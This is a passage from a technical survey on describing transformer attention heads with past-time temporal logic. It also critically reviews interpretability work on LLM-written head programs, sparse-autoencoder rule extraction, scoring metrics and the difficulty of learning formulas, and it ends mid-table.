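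Several studies cover part of this task. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) examines a transformer that receives an LTL formula and produces a sequence on which the formula is true. One of its heads attends mainly to the formula's "until" operator and another to its propositions, but the formula is the model's input, not a description of its heads. *Confidence over Time* (2026) applies signal temporal logic, a version of the logic for real-valued measurements, to a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. Hayes and colleagues specify single heads, but in Python. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, come closest in form, although their predicates are not temporal formulas. They call an attention pattern interpretable only if a predicate on pairs of tokens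 can express it, and they score heads against such predicates in models based on BERT, an older transformer that processes text in both directions.

The formulas and attention weights below are therefore illustrations, not findings about a trained model.

### One formula for two positions

Because an attention weight involves both a reading position i and a position j that it reads, a specification can have four parts:

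- a query condition α, which must be true at i for the rule to apply
- a key condition κ, which must be true at j for j to be a candidate
- a tie-break, which picks the nearest candidate, picks the earliest, or splits the weight evenly
- a default, which receives the weight if α is false or there are no candidates

An attention sink can be the default, as in "otherwise, all weight on position 1". For a string w, the candidates at i are

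$$C_i = \{\, j < i \;:\; w, j \models \kappa \,\}$$

If α is true at i and $C_i$ is not empty, the nearest-match rule predicts a weight of 1 on the largest member of $C_i$, and the even split predicts $1/|C_i|$ on each member.

The proof in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* also separates the query from the keys by constructing one formula for each possible value of the query vector. There are finitely many such values at fixed precision. These formulas describe the value a head outputs, but not the weights that produced it.

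When the tie-break picks a single position, one formula can express the whole rule. Let v be an extra atom that marks exactly one position j. A formula containing v can be true at i exactly when the head at i attends to j, and moving the marker through every position gives the full attention pattern. For a previous-token head, the formula is Yv. If the marker is on position 3, Yv is true only at position 4. Position 1 has no predecessor, so the default applies there.

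An induction head needs one formula for each token a:

$$Q_a \wedge \big((\neg \mathbf{Y}Q_a)\ \mathbf{S}\ (\mathbf{Y}Q_a \wedge v)\big)$$

This is the "since" translation of a nearest-match head, with "the token just before is an a" as the key condition. The formula is true at i if the token there is an a, the marked position comes right after an earlier a, and no position in between comes right after an a. On the string A B A C A it gives:

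| | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A) | 4 (C) | 5 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y$Q_A$ | false | true | false | true | false |
| Position read, nearest match | default | default | 2 | default | 4 |
| Position read, earliest match | default | default | 2 | default | 2 |

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) defines an induction head as one that attends to the position after "the previous occurrence" of the current token, a phrase that suggests the nearest match. The formula for the earliest match is $Q_a$ ∧ P(Y$Q_a$ ∧ ¬PY$Q_a$ ∧ v). The nearest-match and earliest-match rules differ only when a token has occurred at least twice before, so they give the same results in a test on strings with a single repetition.

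Writing the rule as a formula also exposes a case that the verbal definition leaves open. In the string A A, the token after the first A is the second A, which is at the reading position. The strict "since" operator excludes that position, so the formula assigns the weight to the default, although a head in a GPT-style model can attend to its own position.

### Beyond one token at a time

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the complete induction formula joins 50,257 cases with "or". Each case has ten symbols, counting atoms and operators, and the whole formula has 552,826.

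Token equality would shorten this to one rule, "the token before j is the same as the token at i". If the vocabulary is finite, equality adds no new patterns, because the long formula already covers them all. But equality relates two positions, which past LTL cannot do directly, so theorems and tools for LTL do not automatically apply to the shorter version.

Counting, by contrast, adds new patterns, such as the query condition "more a's than b's so far", which no LTL formula can express but the counting logic of Yang and Chiang can. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds an attention quantifier to first-order logic with counting. This quantifier is a term whose value is a softmax-weighted average over the positions that pass a filter. Such a term could reproduce a head's weights exactly if its scores matched the head's, but it would then repeat the head's computation in different notation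 and explain very little. A useful specification has to be simpler than the head, which usually means accepting some error.

For some semantic classes, such as digits, the token alone determines membership, so the atom "digit" just abbreviates a list of tokens. Membership in other classes, such as direct objects, depends on the sentence. *Not All Attention Is Equal* recounts that Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that attend to the direct objects of verbs. An atom for direct objects therefore needs a parser, and the parser's mistakes become part of the specification.

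### Scoring one row

Suppose a head reads A B A C A and we check its weights at position 5. The matches are positions 2 and 4, which both come right after an earlier A.

| | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A) | 4 (C) | 5 (A) | Overlap | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's weights | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | | |
| All on the nearest match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Half on each match | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
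| All on the earliest match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The simplest test checks only which position has the largest weight. It is position 4, as the nearest-match rule predicts, so the rule passes. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) similarly classifies heads by checking whether the most-attended token, the current token and the next token fit a template. A formula with only past operators cannot express these templates at the reading position, because they include the next token.

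Another test adds up the weight on every position that satisfies the key condition. Here the two matches receive 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. Li and colleagues use this kind of score, which they call global relevance. For a head h and a predicate P, they average over the tokens of each text x and then over a set of texts X:

$$GR(P, h) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,[P(x_i, x_j)]$$

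The bracket is 1 if the predicate holds and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on how a head divides its weight among the matches, so it cannot distinguish the three rules in the table.

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares the full distributions. It takes the predicted and actual weights at each position, then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. For "all on the nearest match", the smaller weights sum to 0.50 and the larger ones to 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 1 + 0.05 = 1.50, so the IoU is 0.33. For "half on each match", the sums are 0.80 and 1.20, so the IoU is 0.67. The rule that correctly predicts the largest weight gets half the IoU of the rule that predicts a tie. The two measures disagree because of the 0.30 on position 2, which the largest-weight test ignores.

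That spread may affect how much a head influences the answer. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies how a language model solves small propositional-logic problems, finds five heads that consistently put most of their attention on the rule the question asks about. Other heads with the same role spread their attention more widely, and the paper suggests that this contributes to their weaker effect. A test of the largest weight alone would not show this difference.

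### From rows to whole patterns

IoU has a simple relation to the average overlap between two patterns. For any two numbers, the smaller plus the larger equals their sum. Each row of both patterns sums to 1, so the smaller and larger values in a row add up to 2. If the smaller values in row i add up to $m_i$, the larger ones add up to $2 - m_i$. For n rows with mean overlap m,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{nm}{2n - nm} = \frac{m}{2 - m}$$

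IoU therefore gives the same information as mean overlap but looks stricter. An IoU of 0.70 corresponds to a mean overlap of 0.82, and an IoU of 0.90 to a mean overlap of 0.95. If a rule puts all its weight on one position, the overlap in that row is the head's weight on that position. This makes it easier to interpret the IoU scores Hayes and colleagues use to rank their programs.

Under this formula, the default can also dominate a score. Suppose a text has 100 rows. In 90 of them, nothing matches and the head puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token, as the default predicts. In the other 10, the head puts only 0.10 on the match that an induction rule predicts. The mean overlap is (90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.10)/100 = 0.865, which gives an IoU of 0.76. The specification scores well even though it fails in nearly every row that distinguishes an induction head from an attention sink. Scoring rows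 with and without a match separately would reveal the failure.

Li and colleagues do part of this. Their "matching token" predicate holds if the two tokens are identical, and they count only tokens that occur at least twice in a document. But their formula divides by the total number of tokens, so a document with few repetitions gets a low score whatever the head does. The predicate also holds when a token attends to itself. In the example row, "matching token" receives a weight of 0.20, of which 0.05 comes from position 5 attending to itself.

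They then keep a pattern only if at least one head scores more than three standard deviations above the mean of all heads. This rule finds heads that stand out from the others, but it sets no minimum for how well a head fits the pattern, and under it they would discard a pattern that every head followed.

Authors sometimes add a query condition without calling it one. *A Implies B*, for example, reports one head's attention weights only for prompts that ask about one of the problem's two kinds of reasoning chain, because the head moves the relevant information only in those prompts. In a formal specification, this restriction would be part of α, and readers could check how often it applies.

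### Thresholds and graded truth

Temporal formulas take true or false inputs, so an investigator has to decide which weights count as attending. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) turns every weight above a threshold into 1 and every other weight into 0. In the example row, a threshold of 0.2 leaves positions 2 and 4, which are exactly the matches. A threshold of 0.4 leaves only position 4, as the nearest-match rule predicts. A threshold of 0.6 leaves no positions, and 0.04 leaves all five. Each rule can therefore be true or false depending on the threshold, which is not part of the rule.

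After the cut, the same paper computes a diagonal score, which is the share of 1s that have another 1 in the next row and the next column. A previous-token head scores highly, but so does a head that always attends to its own position or to the position five tokens back. The formula Yv distinguishes these heads because it fixes the distance.

A fixed threshold also means something different at each string length. A weight of 0.10 is half an even share in a string of five tokens, but a hundred times an even share in a string of a thousand. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) corrects for this by dividing a head's attention to the relevant earlier position by a baseline for the other positions, averaged over 200 examples. Uniform attention gives a ratio of 1 at any length. In the example row, the two matches have an average weight of 0.40 and the three other positions about 0.067, which gives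 a ratio of 6.

Signal temporal logic gives each statement a margin, called robustness, instead of a value of true or false. As *Confidence over Time* explains, the robustness of "the value is at least c" is the value minus c, which is positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. For the example row, "the matches receive at least 0.5" has a margin of +0.30, and "the nearest match receives at least 0.6" has a margin of −0.10. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the minimum over all positions.

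The robustness of an "always" formula is the margin of its worst row. If three rows have margins of +0.30, +0.25 and −0.05, the formula "in every row, the matches receive at least 0.5" has a robustness of −0.05, although the mean margin is about +0.17. The minimum is the right measure for a claim meant to have no exceptions. For a soft head on ordinary text, the minimum will usually reflect a single odd row, and the share of rows with a positive margin is more informative. A specification should state whether it uses the minimum or the share, because "the head follows the rule" could refer to either.

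### What a sample supports

Suppose a specification with a fixed threshold holds in every one of N sampled cases. If its true violation rate were p and the cases were independent, the probability of seeing no violation would be $(1-p)^N$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If 3,000 cases contain no violations, the violation rate is below about 0.1%. A single violation raises the bound to about 0.16%. Even the 0.1% bound allows thousands of violations in a few million tokens.

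Tokens from the same text are not independent, because the same names and phrases recur and neighbouring rows share nearly all their context. If the 3,000 cases come from ten stories, a cautious investigator would count them as ten independent cases. If none of the ten stories contains a violation, the investigator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such stories contain one.

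The bound also assumes that the investigator chose the specification before looking at the sample. Trying 1,000 formulas and keeping one that has no violations makes it more likely that the chosen formula passed by chance. Correcting for this replaces the 3 in 3/N with 3 plus the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 9.9, which raises the bound for 3,000 cases to 0.33%. The correction is unnecessary if the investigator tests the chosen formula on a fresh sample.

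However large the sample, the result applies only to the kind of input sampled. A rule that holds on children's stories may fail on computer code. Selecting inputs by the model's behaviour narrows the claim further. For the heads it associates with the final decision, *A Implies B* shows attention weights only from prompts that the model answered correctly, about 70% of the total.

When inputs are restricted, it is sometimes possible to bound a rule's score on all of them without sampling. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) analyses a small transformer that reads logical formulas with ten clauses of two literals each. It derives from the model that the final ":" token gives each of the 41 tokens a weight between about 0.0209 and 0.0285, whatever the formula. An even share is 0.0244, so the rule "spread the weight evenly" has an overlap of at least 0.85 on every such input.

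### Learning formulas from traces

Researchers in formal methods have developed algorithms that learn LTL formulas from traces, which are recorded sequences of a system's behaviour, so investigators do not have to write every formula by hand. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, define the standard task as finding a smallest formula that is true on every trace in a positive set and false on every trace in a negative set.

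In *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that collects office waste. In a positive trace, the robot visits the office and later the waste container. In a negative trace, it visits them in the opposite order. The formula F(o ∧ FXc) separates the two, where F means "now or at some later point", X means "at the next step", and o and c stand for the office and the container. If the researchers add negative traces in which the robot also enters a wet area, the formula needs another clause requiring that the robot never enter that area.

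The task would be trivial if the formula could be any size. An algorithm could list how each positive trace differs from every negative one and join the lists with "or". Neider and Roy note that such a formula overfits, because it records the differences in the sample rather than a general pattern. Negative traces are also essential, since the formula "true" fits any set of positive ones.

The marker v turns a head's attention pattern into this kind of data. Each pair of positions i and j gives one trace, which is the text up to i with the marker on j. The trace is positive if the weight exceeds the threshold. The learned formula must be true at the end of the positive traces and false at the end of the negative ones. Most of these algorithms use future operators, but reading the traces backwards turns "next" into "yesterday". Neider and Roy also list a tool by Arif and colleagues that learns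 past formulas directly.

Position 5 of A B A C A yields five traces. With a threshold of 0.4, only the trace with the marker on position 4 is positive, and the smallest formula that fits is Yv, the formula for a previous-token head. Position 4 is both the previous token and the nearest match, so this row supports a previous-token head and a nearest-match head equally. A string such as A B C D A would distinguish them because its match is at position 2.

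With a threshold of 0.2, Yv no longer fits, but P(v ∧ Y$Q_A$) and P(v ∧ ¬$Q_A$) both fit. The first describes a head that reads tokens that follow an A, and the second describes a head that reads tokens other than A. The two formulas are the same size, and *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), which uses a solver to learn smallest formulas, gives no rule for choosing among formulas of equal size. Testing both formulas on more varied strings would distinguish them.

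To handle noisy labels, Raha and colleagues let their algorithm return a formula that misclassifies up to a chosen share of the traces, and they test limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. A text of 200 tokens gives 20,100 pairs of positions. If each row has one positive pair, a formula that is always false misclassifies only 200 pairs, just under 1%, and would pass at all three limits. An error measure for attention data would therefore have to weight positive and negative traces separately.

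### Why the search is hard

The solver-based method builds a set of logical constraints for each size n, starting at 1. The constraints have a solution exactly when some formula of size n fits the sample, and the solution encodes that formula. The first size with a solution gives a smallest formula. Enumeration starts with the atoms and builds larger formulas from smaller ones. It stores each formula's truth values on the sample as a string of bits, so applying "next" only shifts the bits. When several formulas have identical truth values on the sample, it keeps only one.

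Both methods struggle because the number of formulas grows exponentially with their size. For a logic without "until" or negation, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, bound the number of formulas of size up to k by $(4|\Sigma| + 20)^k$, where |Σ| is the number of different tokens. The base is 32 for three tokens and 201,048 for GPT-2's vocabulary. The bound is loose, but a tighter one would not remove the difficulty. Mascle and colleagues prove that finding a smallest formula is NP-complete even with only "next" and "and" and a two-letter alphabet, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Reversing the strings gives the same result for "yesterday" and "and".

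A large vocabulary makes some easy problems hard. With only "eventually" and "or", the task can be solved efficiently for any fixed alphabet but is NP-complete if the alphabet can grow with the input. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest set that shares at least one member with each of several given sets. An investigator faces the same problem when looking for the smallest class of tokens that accounts for every case where a head attends to something.

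Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) report in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* that enumerating all formulas is not feasible in practice much beyond size 8. Their tool, BOLT, stops enumerating near that size and combines the formulas it has found with "and" and "or". It is more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70% of the benchmarks. They also report that Scarlet, the tool by Raha and colleagues, is unreliable above size 15.

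Scarlet also lacks "until", the future-time counterpart of "since", so it cannot search for the induction formula in the form given above. The volume of data is another obstacle, because Scarlet failed on samples generated from a formula for "visit three places in this order" once there were 6,000 traces of ten steps each. One 200-token text produces more than three times as many traces, most of them much longer.

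The induction formula for even a single token has ten symbols, or eleven with the reflexive "since" that corresponds to these tools' "until". Either way, it is too long for full enumeration. A formula learned token by token would also cover only the tokens that recur in the sample.

Some preparation of the traces would avoid both problems. Because every trace ends at the reading position, an investigator can add an atom e to each position whose token is the same as the last one. The induction rule for the entire vocabulary then shrinks to eight symbols:

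$$(\neg \mathbf{Y}e)\ \mathbf{S}\ (\mathbf{Y}e \wedge v)$$

This brings the formula close to the size that enumeration can handle, but only because the investigator already suspected that repeated tokens matter. A search over the original atoms would have had to find the role of repeated tokens without that hint.

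## Programs and rules fitted to the attention patterns of trained models

Descriptions of heads in trained models also depend on a guess about what matters. Researchers have produced them by inspecting attention patterns, asking a language model to write Python programs, and computing directly from a head's weights.

### Predicates written by people

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical combinations of concepts that closely approximate the behaviour of individual neurons in image and language models.

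In 2021, Li and colleagues had people search for patterns in attention heads. They used BERT-based models that pick summary sentences from news articles or divide texts by topic, and estimated how much each head mattered to the task. They then inspected the three most important heads in each layer on five random texts per task, which took less than an hour. In more than half of the important heads, tokens attended to other copies of themselves, to tokens in the same sentence or passage, or to their immediate neighbours. Some of the other important heads showed no pattern they could interpret.

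They also built the patterns into new models, using masks or fixed weights that force a head to follow a predicate. In a model with six layers of eight heads, doing this to four heads per layer raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 40.50 to 41.42. The copy and same-sentence masks together produced most of this gain, adding 0.84 points, but neither added more than 0.05 alone. The neighbour patterns alone lowered the score by 0.16.

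The gains show that the predicates are useful constraints to train with. They are weaker evidence about the original heads, because the mask forces a head to satisfy the predicate. The list of predicates is also limited to patterns that a few people noticed in ten texts.

### Programs written by a language model

Hayes and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write programs that describe attention patterns. They run the model under study on short children's stories from the TinyStories dataset and record each head's attention patterns. For each head, they list the pairs of tokens connected by the largest 2.5% of the weights and put the list into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Claude then writes a Python function that takes only a text and returns a full attention pattern. The function has no access to the model's internal vectors, but it can call standard libraries for numerical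 work and grammatical analysis.

The filter affects which attention patterns Claude can detect. In a 200-token story, the largest 2.5% of attention weights number about 500, and if the head is sink-dominated, up to 200 of those are on the first token.

A function that does not run scores zero. Hayes and colleagues score the others by IoU, the overlap measure described earlier. They then show Claude the stories on which its function scored best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns side by side, and ask for one revision. They keep whichever version scores better on held-out stories as the head's program.

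They did this for all 144 heads of BERT-base, 144 of GPT-2 small, 704 of TinyLlama-1.1B and 672 of Llama-3B. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, from fewer than 4,000 candidates. The library cost about $150, or nine cents per program. The paper's abstract gives the total as "fewer than 1,000" programs, and the discrepancy remains in the latest version. BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama have 992 heads between them, so the smaller number may date from a count without Llama-3B.

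### What such a program contains

*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li from August 2025, includes several short programs. One spreads each token's weight evenly over all later punctuation marks, or puts it on the token itself if none follow. For "Yes , I know ." it predicts that "Yes" gives half its weight to the comma and half to the full stop, that the next three tokens give all their weight to the full stop, and that the full stop attends to itself. Finally, the program adds 0.0001 to every entry in the attention matrix and rescales the rows.

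This program has the same four parts as a temporal-logic specification. The query condition is always true, the key condition is "contains a punctuation mark", the tie-break is an even split, and the default is the reading position. The only difference from the earlier examples is that it attends to later positions, which is possible in BERT but not in GPT-2.

Another program calls a parser to find which words depend on which, then splits each word's attention weight evenly among the words directly above and below it in the parse tree.

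Anyone reading the code can find an error in it. It assumes that, after one special token at the start, the parser's words and the tokenizer's tokens match one to one. If the tokenizer splits a long word into two pieces, every later word is off by one position. One row near the end then contains only zeros, and rescaling it divides zero by zero. A phrase such as "attends along grammatical dependencies" doesn't define what should happen with split words, so nobody could check whether it fails on them.

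The same page includes a function that fits a weighted sum of several programs to a head, whereas the 2026 paper assigns each head a single program. A weighted sum suits soft attention. For example, if a head always puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token and 0.4 on the previous one, the best single-position program overlaps with it by 0.6, an IoU of 0.43, but a mixture of two programs could match it exactly. However, the function uses ordinary linear regression, which allows negative coefficients, so its output is not always a possible attention pattern.

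### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues compare the programs with three baselines. One puts each row's weight on a random token, another puts every row's weight on the same random token, and the last spreads the weight evenly. The best program in the library beats all of them in every model. BERT is the hardest of the four models to fit, and most of its heads have low scores. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to its bidirectional attention, which makes its patterns more complex. They also find that some programs predict structure that the head lacks, such as a diagonal line that is missing from a BERT head's actual pattern.

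A baseline that always picks the first token would have been more informative. If a head puts 85% of its weight on the first token on average, a one-line program that puts all the weight there gets an IoU of 0.74, the same as the average Hayes and colleagues report for the best programs in TinyLlama. Without this baseline, readers cannot tell how much the more elaborate programs add.

The reported averages also conflict. The main text gives GPT-2's best programs a mean IoU of 0.69, but the appendix gives 0.61. These correspond to average overlaps of 0.82 and 0.76. For Llama-3B, the main text reports a mean of 0.79, but the abstract gives a median of 0.70 for the best-fitting model, so Llama-3B's median can be no higher than that. Both figures could be correct only if at least half of Llama-3B's heads scored 0.70 or less and the other half averaged at least 0.88. The appendix, however, describes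 Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and weaker than the confident matches in GPT-2.

These conflicts matter because Hayes and colleagues claim that larger models are easier to describe. They suggest that when a model has more heads, each one can take a narrower role. The programs that Claude wrote for particular heads point the other way:

| | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 704 |
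| Mean IoU of the best program in the library (main text) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gain over the program written for the head | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Mean IoU of the program written for the head (by subtraction) | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Heads whose own program is the best one | 6 | 1 |

With the appendix's figure for GPT-2, the programs written for its heads would average 0.46, still above TinyLlama's 0.35. So TinyLlama scores higher than GPT-2 only when each head can be matched with a program written for another head. Hayes and colleagues define the library for this comparison as all programs written for heads of the same model. This library has 704 programs for TinyLlama and only 144 for GPT-2, and a larger library raises the best score even if the heads are no simpler.

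In 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program written for a different head fits better than the one written from the head's own data. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. It also means that the pipeline rarely produces a good description of a head by studying that head, and that the useful step is searching the finished library. In Llama-3B, a small set of recurring programs accounts for nearly all layers and heads.

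Hayes and colleagues had Claude sort the library's programs into six categories based on their written descriptions. In GPT-2, first-token programs dominate the early layers, and programs about syntax are more common in the middle ones. Hayes and colleagues warn that two programs in the same category can treat other tokens differently. A head whose best match is a first-token program may therefore do something more specific on the few rows where it attends to other tokens.

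### Replacing heads with programs

A program that returns an attention pattern can replace a head's queries and keys. In the replacement experiments, the model uses the program's attention weights but keeps the head's value vectors, so the experiments test the description of the pattern without changing the information at each position. Hayes and colleagues replace the heads' patterns in descending order of IoU.

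They measure the damage by perplexity on TinyStories. When they replace a quarter of the heads (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B), they report an average increase "as low as" 16%, for example from 10 to 11.6.

Two comparisons help to interpret this figure. When Hayes and colleagues give heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rises by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads have been replaced. They also delete heads' contributions by setting them to zero. Deletion does less damage than programs from the wrong category, but in GPT-2 and Llama-3B it does more damage than the chosen programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement with the chosen programs are indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads are gone.

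The wrong-category result shows that the choice of pattern matters, but it is weaker evidence for the chosen programs, because doing nothing also beats a wrong program by a wide margin. If the first heads on the list mostly attend to the first token, a wrong program makes them copy information from positions to which they normally give little attention. This adds misleading input to the loss of the head. A tougher comparison would give every head the same first-token program, or a different program from the right category.

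Hayes and colleagues likewise attribute the TinyLlama result to removable sinks at the top of the list, and the programs' advantage to heads further down. They also find a strong negative correlation between a program's IoU and the damage it does. Some of this correlation would exist even if accurate prediction did nothing to limit the damage, because heads dominated by sinks are easy to predict and can also be removed with little harm.

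They also tested the edited models on six multiple-choice benchmarks of science, physical, social and common-sense reasoning. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads caused no significant loss, and they conclude that programs can almost completely capture what that share of heads does. But deleting the same heads gives nearly the same scores until about half the heads are gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. So over most of the range they base their conclusion on, these benchmarks cannot be used to tell a correct program from a deleted head.

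Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that programs and deletion are interchangeable for the most removable heads, and that programs do better once replacement reaches heads whose work affects benchmark scores. They add that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex, that slight improvements at low replacement levels may come from pruning, and that a substantial fraction of heads have an IoU below 0.40. They still want descriptions of removable heads, because these heads may help show how a model will generalise.

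The perplexity results in GPT-2 and Llama-3B are the best evidence for the programs. In both models, the programs preserve some function that deleting the heads removes, even for the first heads on the list. The comparison does not measure how much of that function goes beyond attending to the first token.

### Rules for what a head writes

Hayes and colleagues describe which tokens a head attends to, while *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes the head's output. It does so using features, directions in a model's vectors that each tend to be active in a particular kind of context. The features are found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Friedman and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features for each of GPT-2 small's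 144 heads, using two billion tokens of web text. For the vectors entering each layer, they used published autoencoders with 24,576 features.

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what the texts have in common. Friedman and colleagues derive a description from the head's weights instead. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the activation of input feature k at position i. For a given output feature, the value score $v_k$ measures how much k promotes that feature if the head reads it. The attention score $s_{q,k}$ measures how strongly a reading position with feature q attends to a position with feature k. The output feature's activation at position t is then

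$$g_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, v_k\Big), \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, s_{q,k}\Big)$$

where σ typically turns negative numbers into zero. If $s_{q,k}$ and $v_k$ are both high, the output feature becomes active when q appears after k. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule and write it [k] … [q] → g. If a feature k′ attracts attention from q but has a low or negative value score, its presence suppresses the output, which gives an absence rule. When promoting and suppressing features compete, the result can depend on how often each occurs, which gives a counting rule.

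The paper illustrates the rules with a head that makes "English" more likely after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", except when the city is Montreal. But its experiments stop at the output feature and do not link it to the words the model will predict. The rules therefore specify how information moves, and showing an effect on the logits would require further evidence.

### Extracting and scoring the rules

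With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million pairs of a query feature and a key feature. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of those the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores (weight-based) or by how much the output feature would change, measured on a small set of texts, if the pair's attention score changed slightly (gradient-based).

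One first-layer feature is most active on sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its top key is "If" (value score 0.139), and the top query for that key is "then" (attention score 0.132), giving a product of 0.018. This pair explains most of what the feature does. The next key, "Both", has "én", "pos69" and "pos81" as its top queries, and its best product is 0.008. "pos69" and "pos81" look like features for positions 69 and 81, which the 64-token test texts never reach. Pairs that cannot occur in the data may partly explain why the gradient-based ranking finds more of the active cases with fewer rules.

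Other features need longer lists of rules. One feature responds to many phrases about cars, and its rules pair keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" with queries such as "sober", "cruise" and "accelerate". Friedman and colleagues join the pairs with "or", so the combined rule predicts that the feature is active whenever any pair matches.

Friedman and colleagues scored the rules by sampling 100 features per head and testing whether the skip-gram rules predict when each feature is active. The positive examples are the texts on which the feature is most active, and the negative examples are random texts on which it is inactive. They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The fit is worse in higher layers, where features also need more rules. They suggest that the input features may be part of the reason.

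A hundred rules is a lot for a person to read, though a computer can process them easily. If every output feature of GPT-2 small's attention heads needed that many, the 294,912 features would take about 29 million rules.

The test is also easier than it sounds, because a random text is unlikely to resemble the positive examples and so seldom contains a key and query that match while the feature stays inactive. Friedman and colleagues point out that this favours recall (the share of active cases the rules find) over precision (the share of the rules' positive predictions that are right). Absence rules would make a difference in these near misses, but the test contains few of them, so a list of skip-gram rules can score well without absence rules. The scoring also favours short lists, because Friedman and colleagues count a list's precision as perfect if it never predicts that the feature is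 active.

### Absence and counting

For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues take the strongest key k and query q and look for a distractor, a feature that attracts more attention from q than k does and has a negative value score. They give different figures for how often one exists: over a fourth of first-layer features in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority of skip-gram features in the results section. The last figure may cover all layers, since distractors become more common in higher layers, but that would not explain why the two first-layer figures differ.

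In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples with a matching key and query also contain the distractor, and the output feature is less active in them on average. To test whether the distractor causes this, Friedman and colleagues took texts that match a first-layer skip-gram rule and added one to four copies of the distracting word at the beginning. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy. Any added word shifts the original words' positions and receives some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would show how much of the fall is specific to the distractor.

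One example is a feature that is active on the "com" at the end of web addresses. Its main key is "://", with a value score of 0.119. The word "twitter" has a value score of only −0.007, but it gets more attention from "com" than "://" does, with an attention score of 0.097 against 0.079. Since the negative value is about a seventeenth the size of the positive one, "twitter" must suppress the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". A person who read only the texts that activate the feature most would describe it as "end of a web address" and miss that "twitter" suppresses it.

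Counting rules are rarer in their results. One of the few examples they show is a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

In a soft head, what looks like an absence rule can be a counting rule that nobody has tested with enough copies of the key. Suppose each copy of the key has an exponentiated attention score of 1 and a value score of 2, each copy of the distractor has 3 and −1, and all other tokens have a value score of 0. With m keys and n distractors, the sum inside σ in the formula for the output feature is 2m − 3n divided by a positive total, so the feature is active exactly when 2m > 3n. One key with no distractor activates the feature, and adding one distractor switches it off, which looks like an absence rule, but adding a second key switches it back on.

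### The rules as temporal formulas

Friedman and colleagues' rules for first-layer features translate directly into formulas of past temporal logic, although their paper mentions logic only as related theory. A skip-gram rule applies when the current token is q and k occurred earlier, which is $Q_q$ ∧ P$Q_k$. Their test also lets k be at the current position, so the exact version replaces P$Q_k$ with ($Q_k$ ∨ P$Q_k$). A list of rules is a disjunction of such formulas, and an absence rule adds ¬P$Q_{k'}$. All of these formulas use P as their only temporal operator, so they stay within the logic that Li and Cotterell matched with fixed-precision soft attention.

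Some counting rules need no additions to the logic. For example, P($Q_g$ ∧ P$Q_g$) expresses "at least two earlier copies of *games*", where g stands for "games". But rules that compare two unbounded counts, such as 2m > 3n, need the counting logic of Yang and Chiang.

Writing the web-address rule as a formula exposes an ambiguity. Friedman and colleagues summarise the feature as web addresses except those that contain "twitter", but they also write that it is suppressed if "twitter" appears anywhere in the sequence. These are different conditions. Let c, s and w stand for "com", "://" and "twitter". The formulas have these values at the final "com" of three invented texts:

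| Text | $Q_c$ ∧ P$Q_s$ | $Q_c$ ∧ P$Q_s$ ∧ ¬P$Q_w$ | $Q_c$ ∧ (¬$Q_w$ S $Q_s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| http :// video . com | true | true | true |
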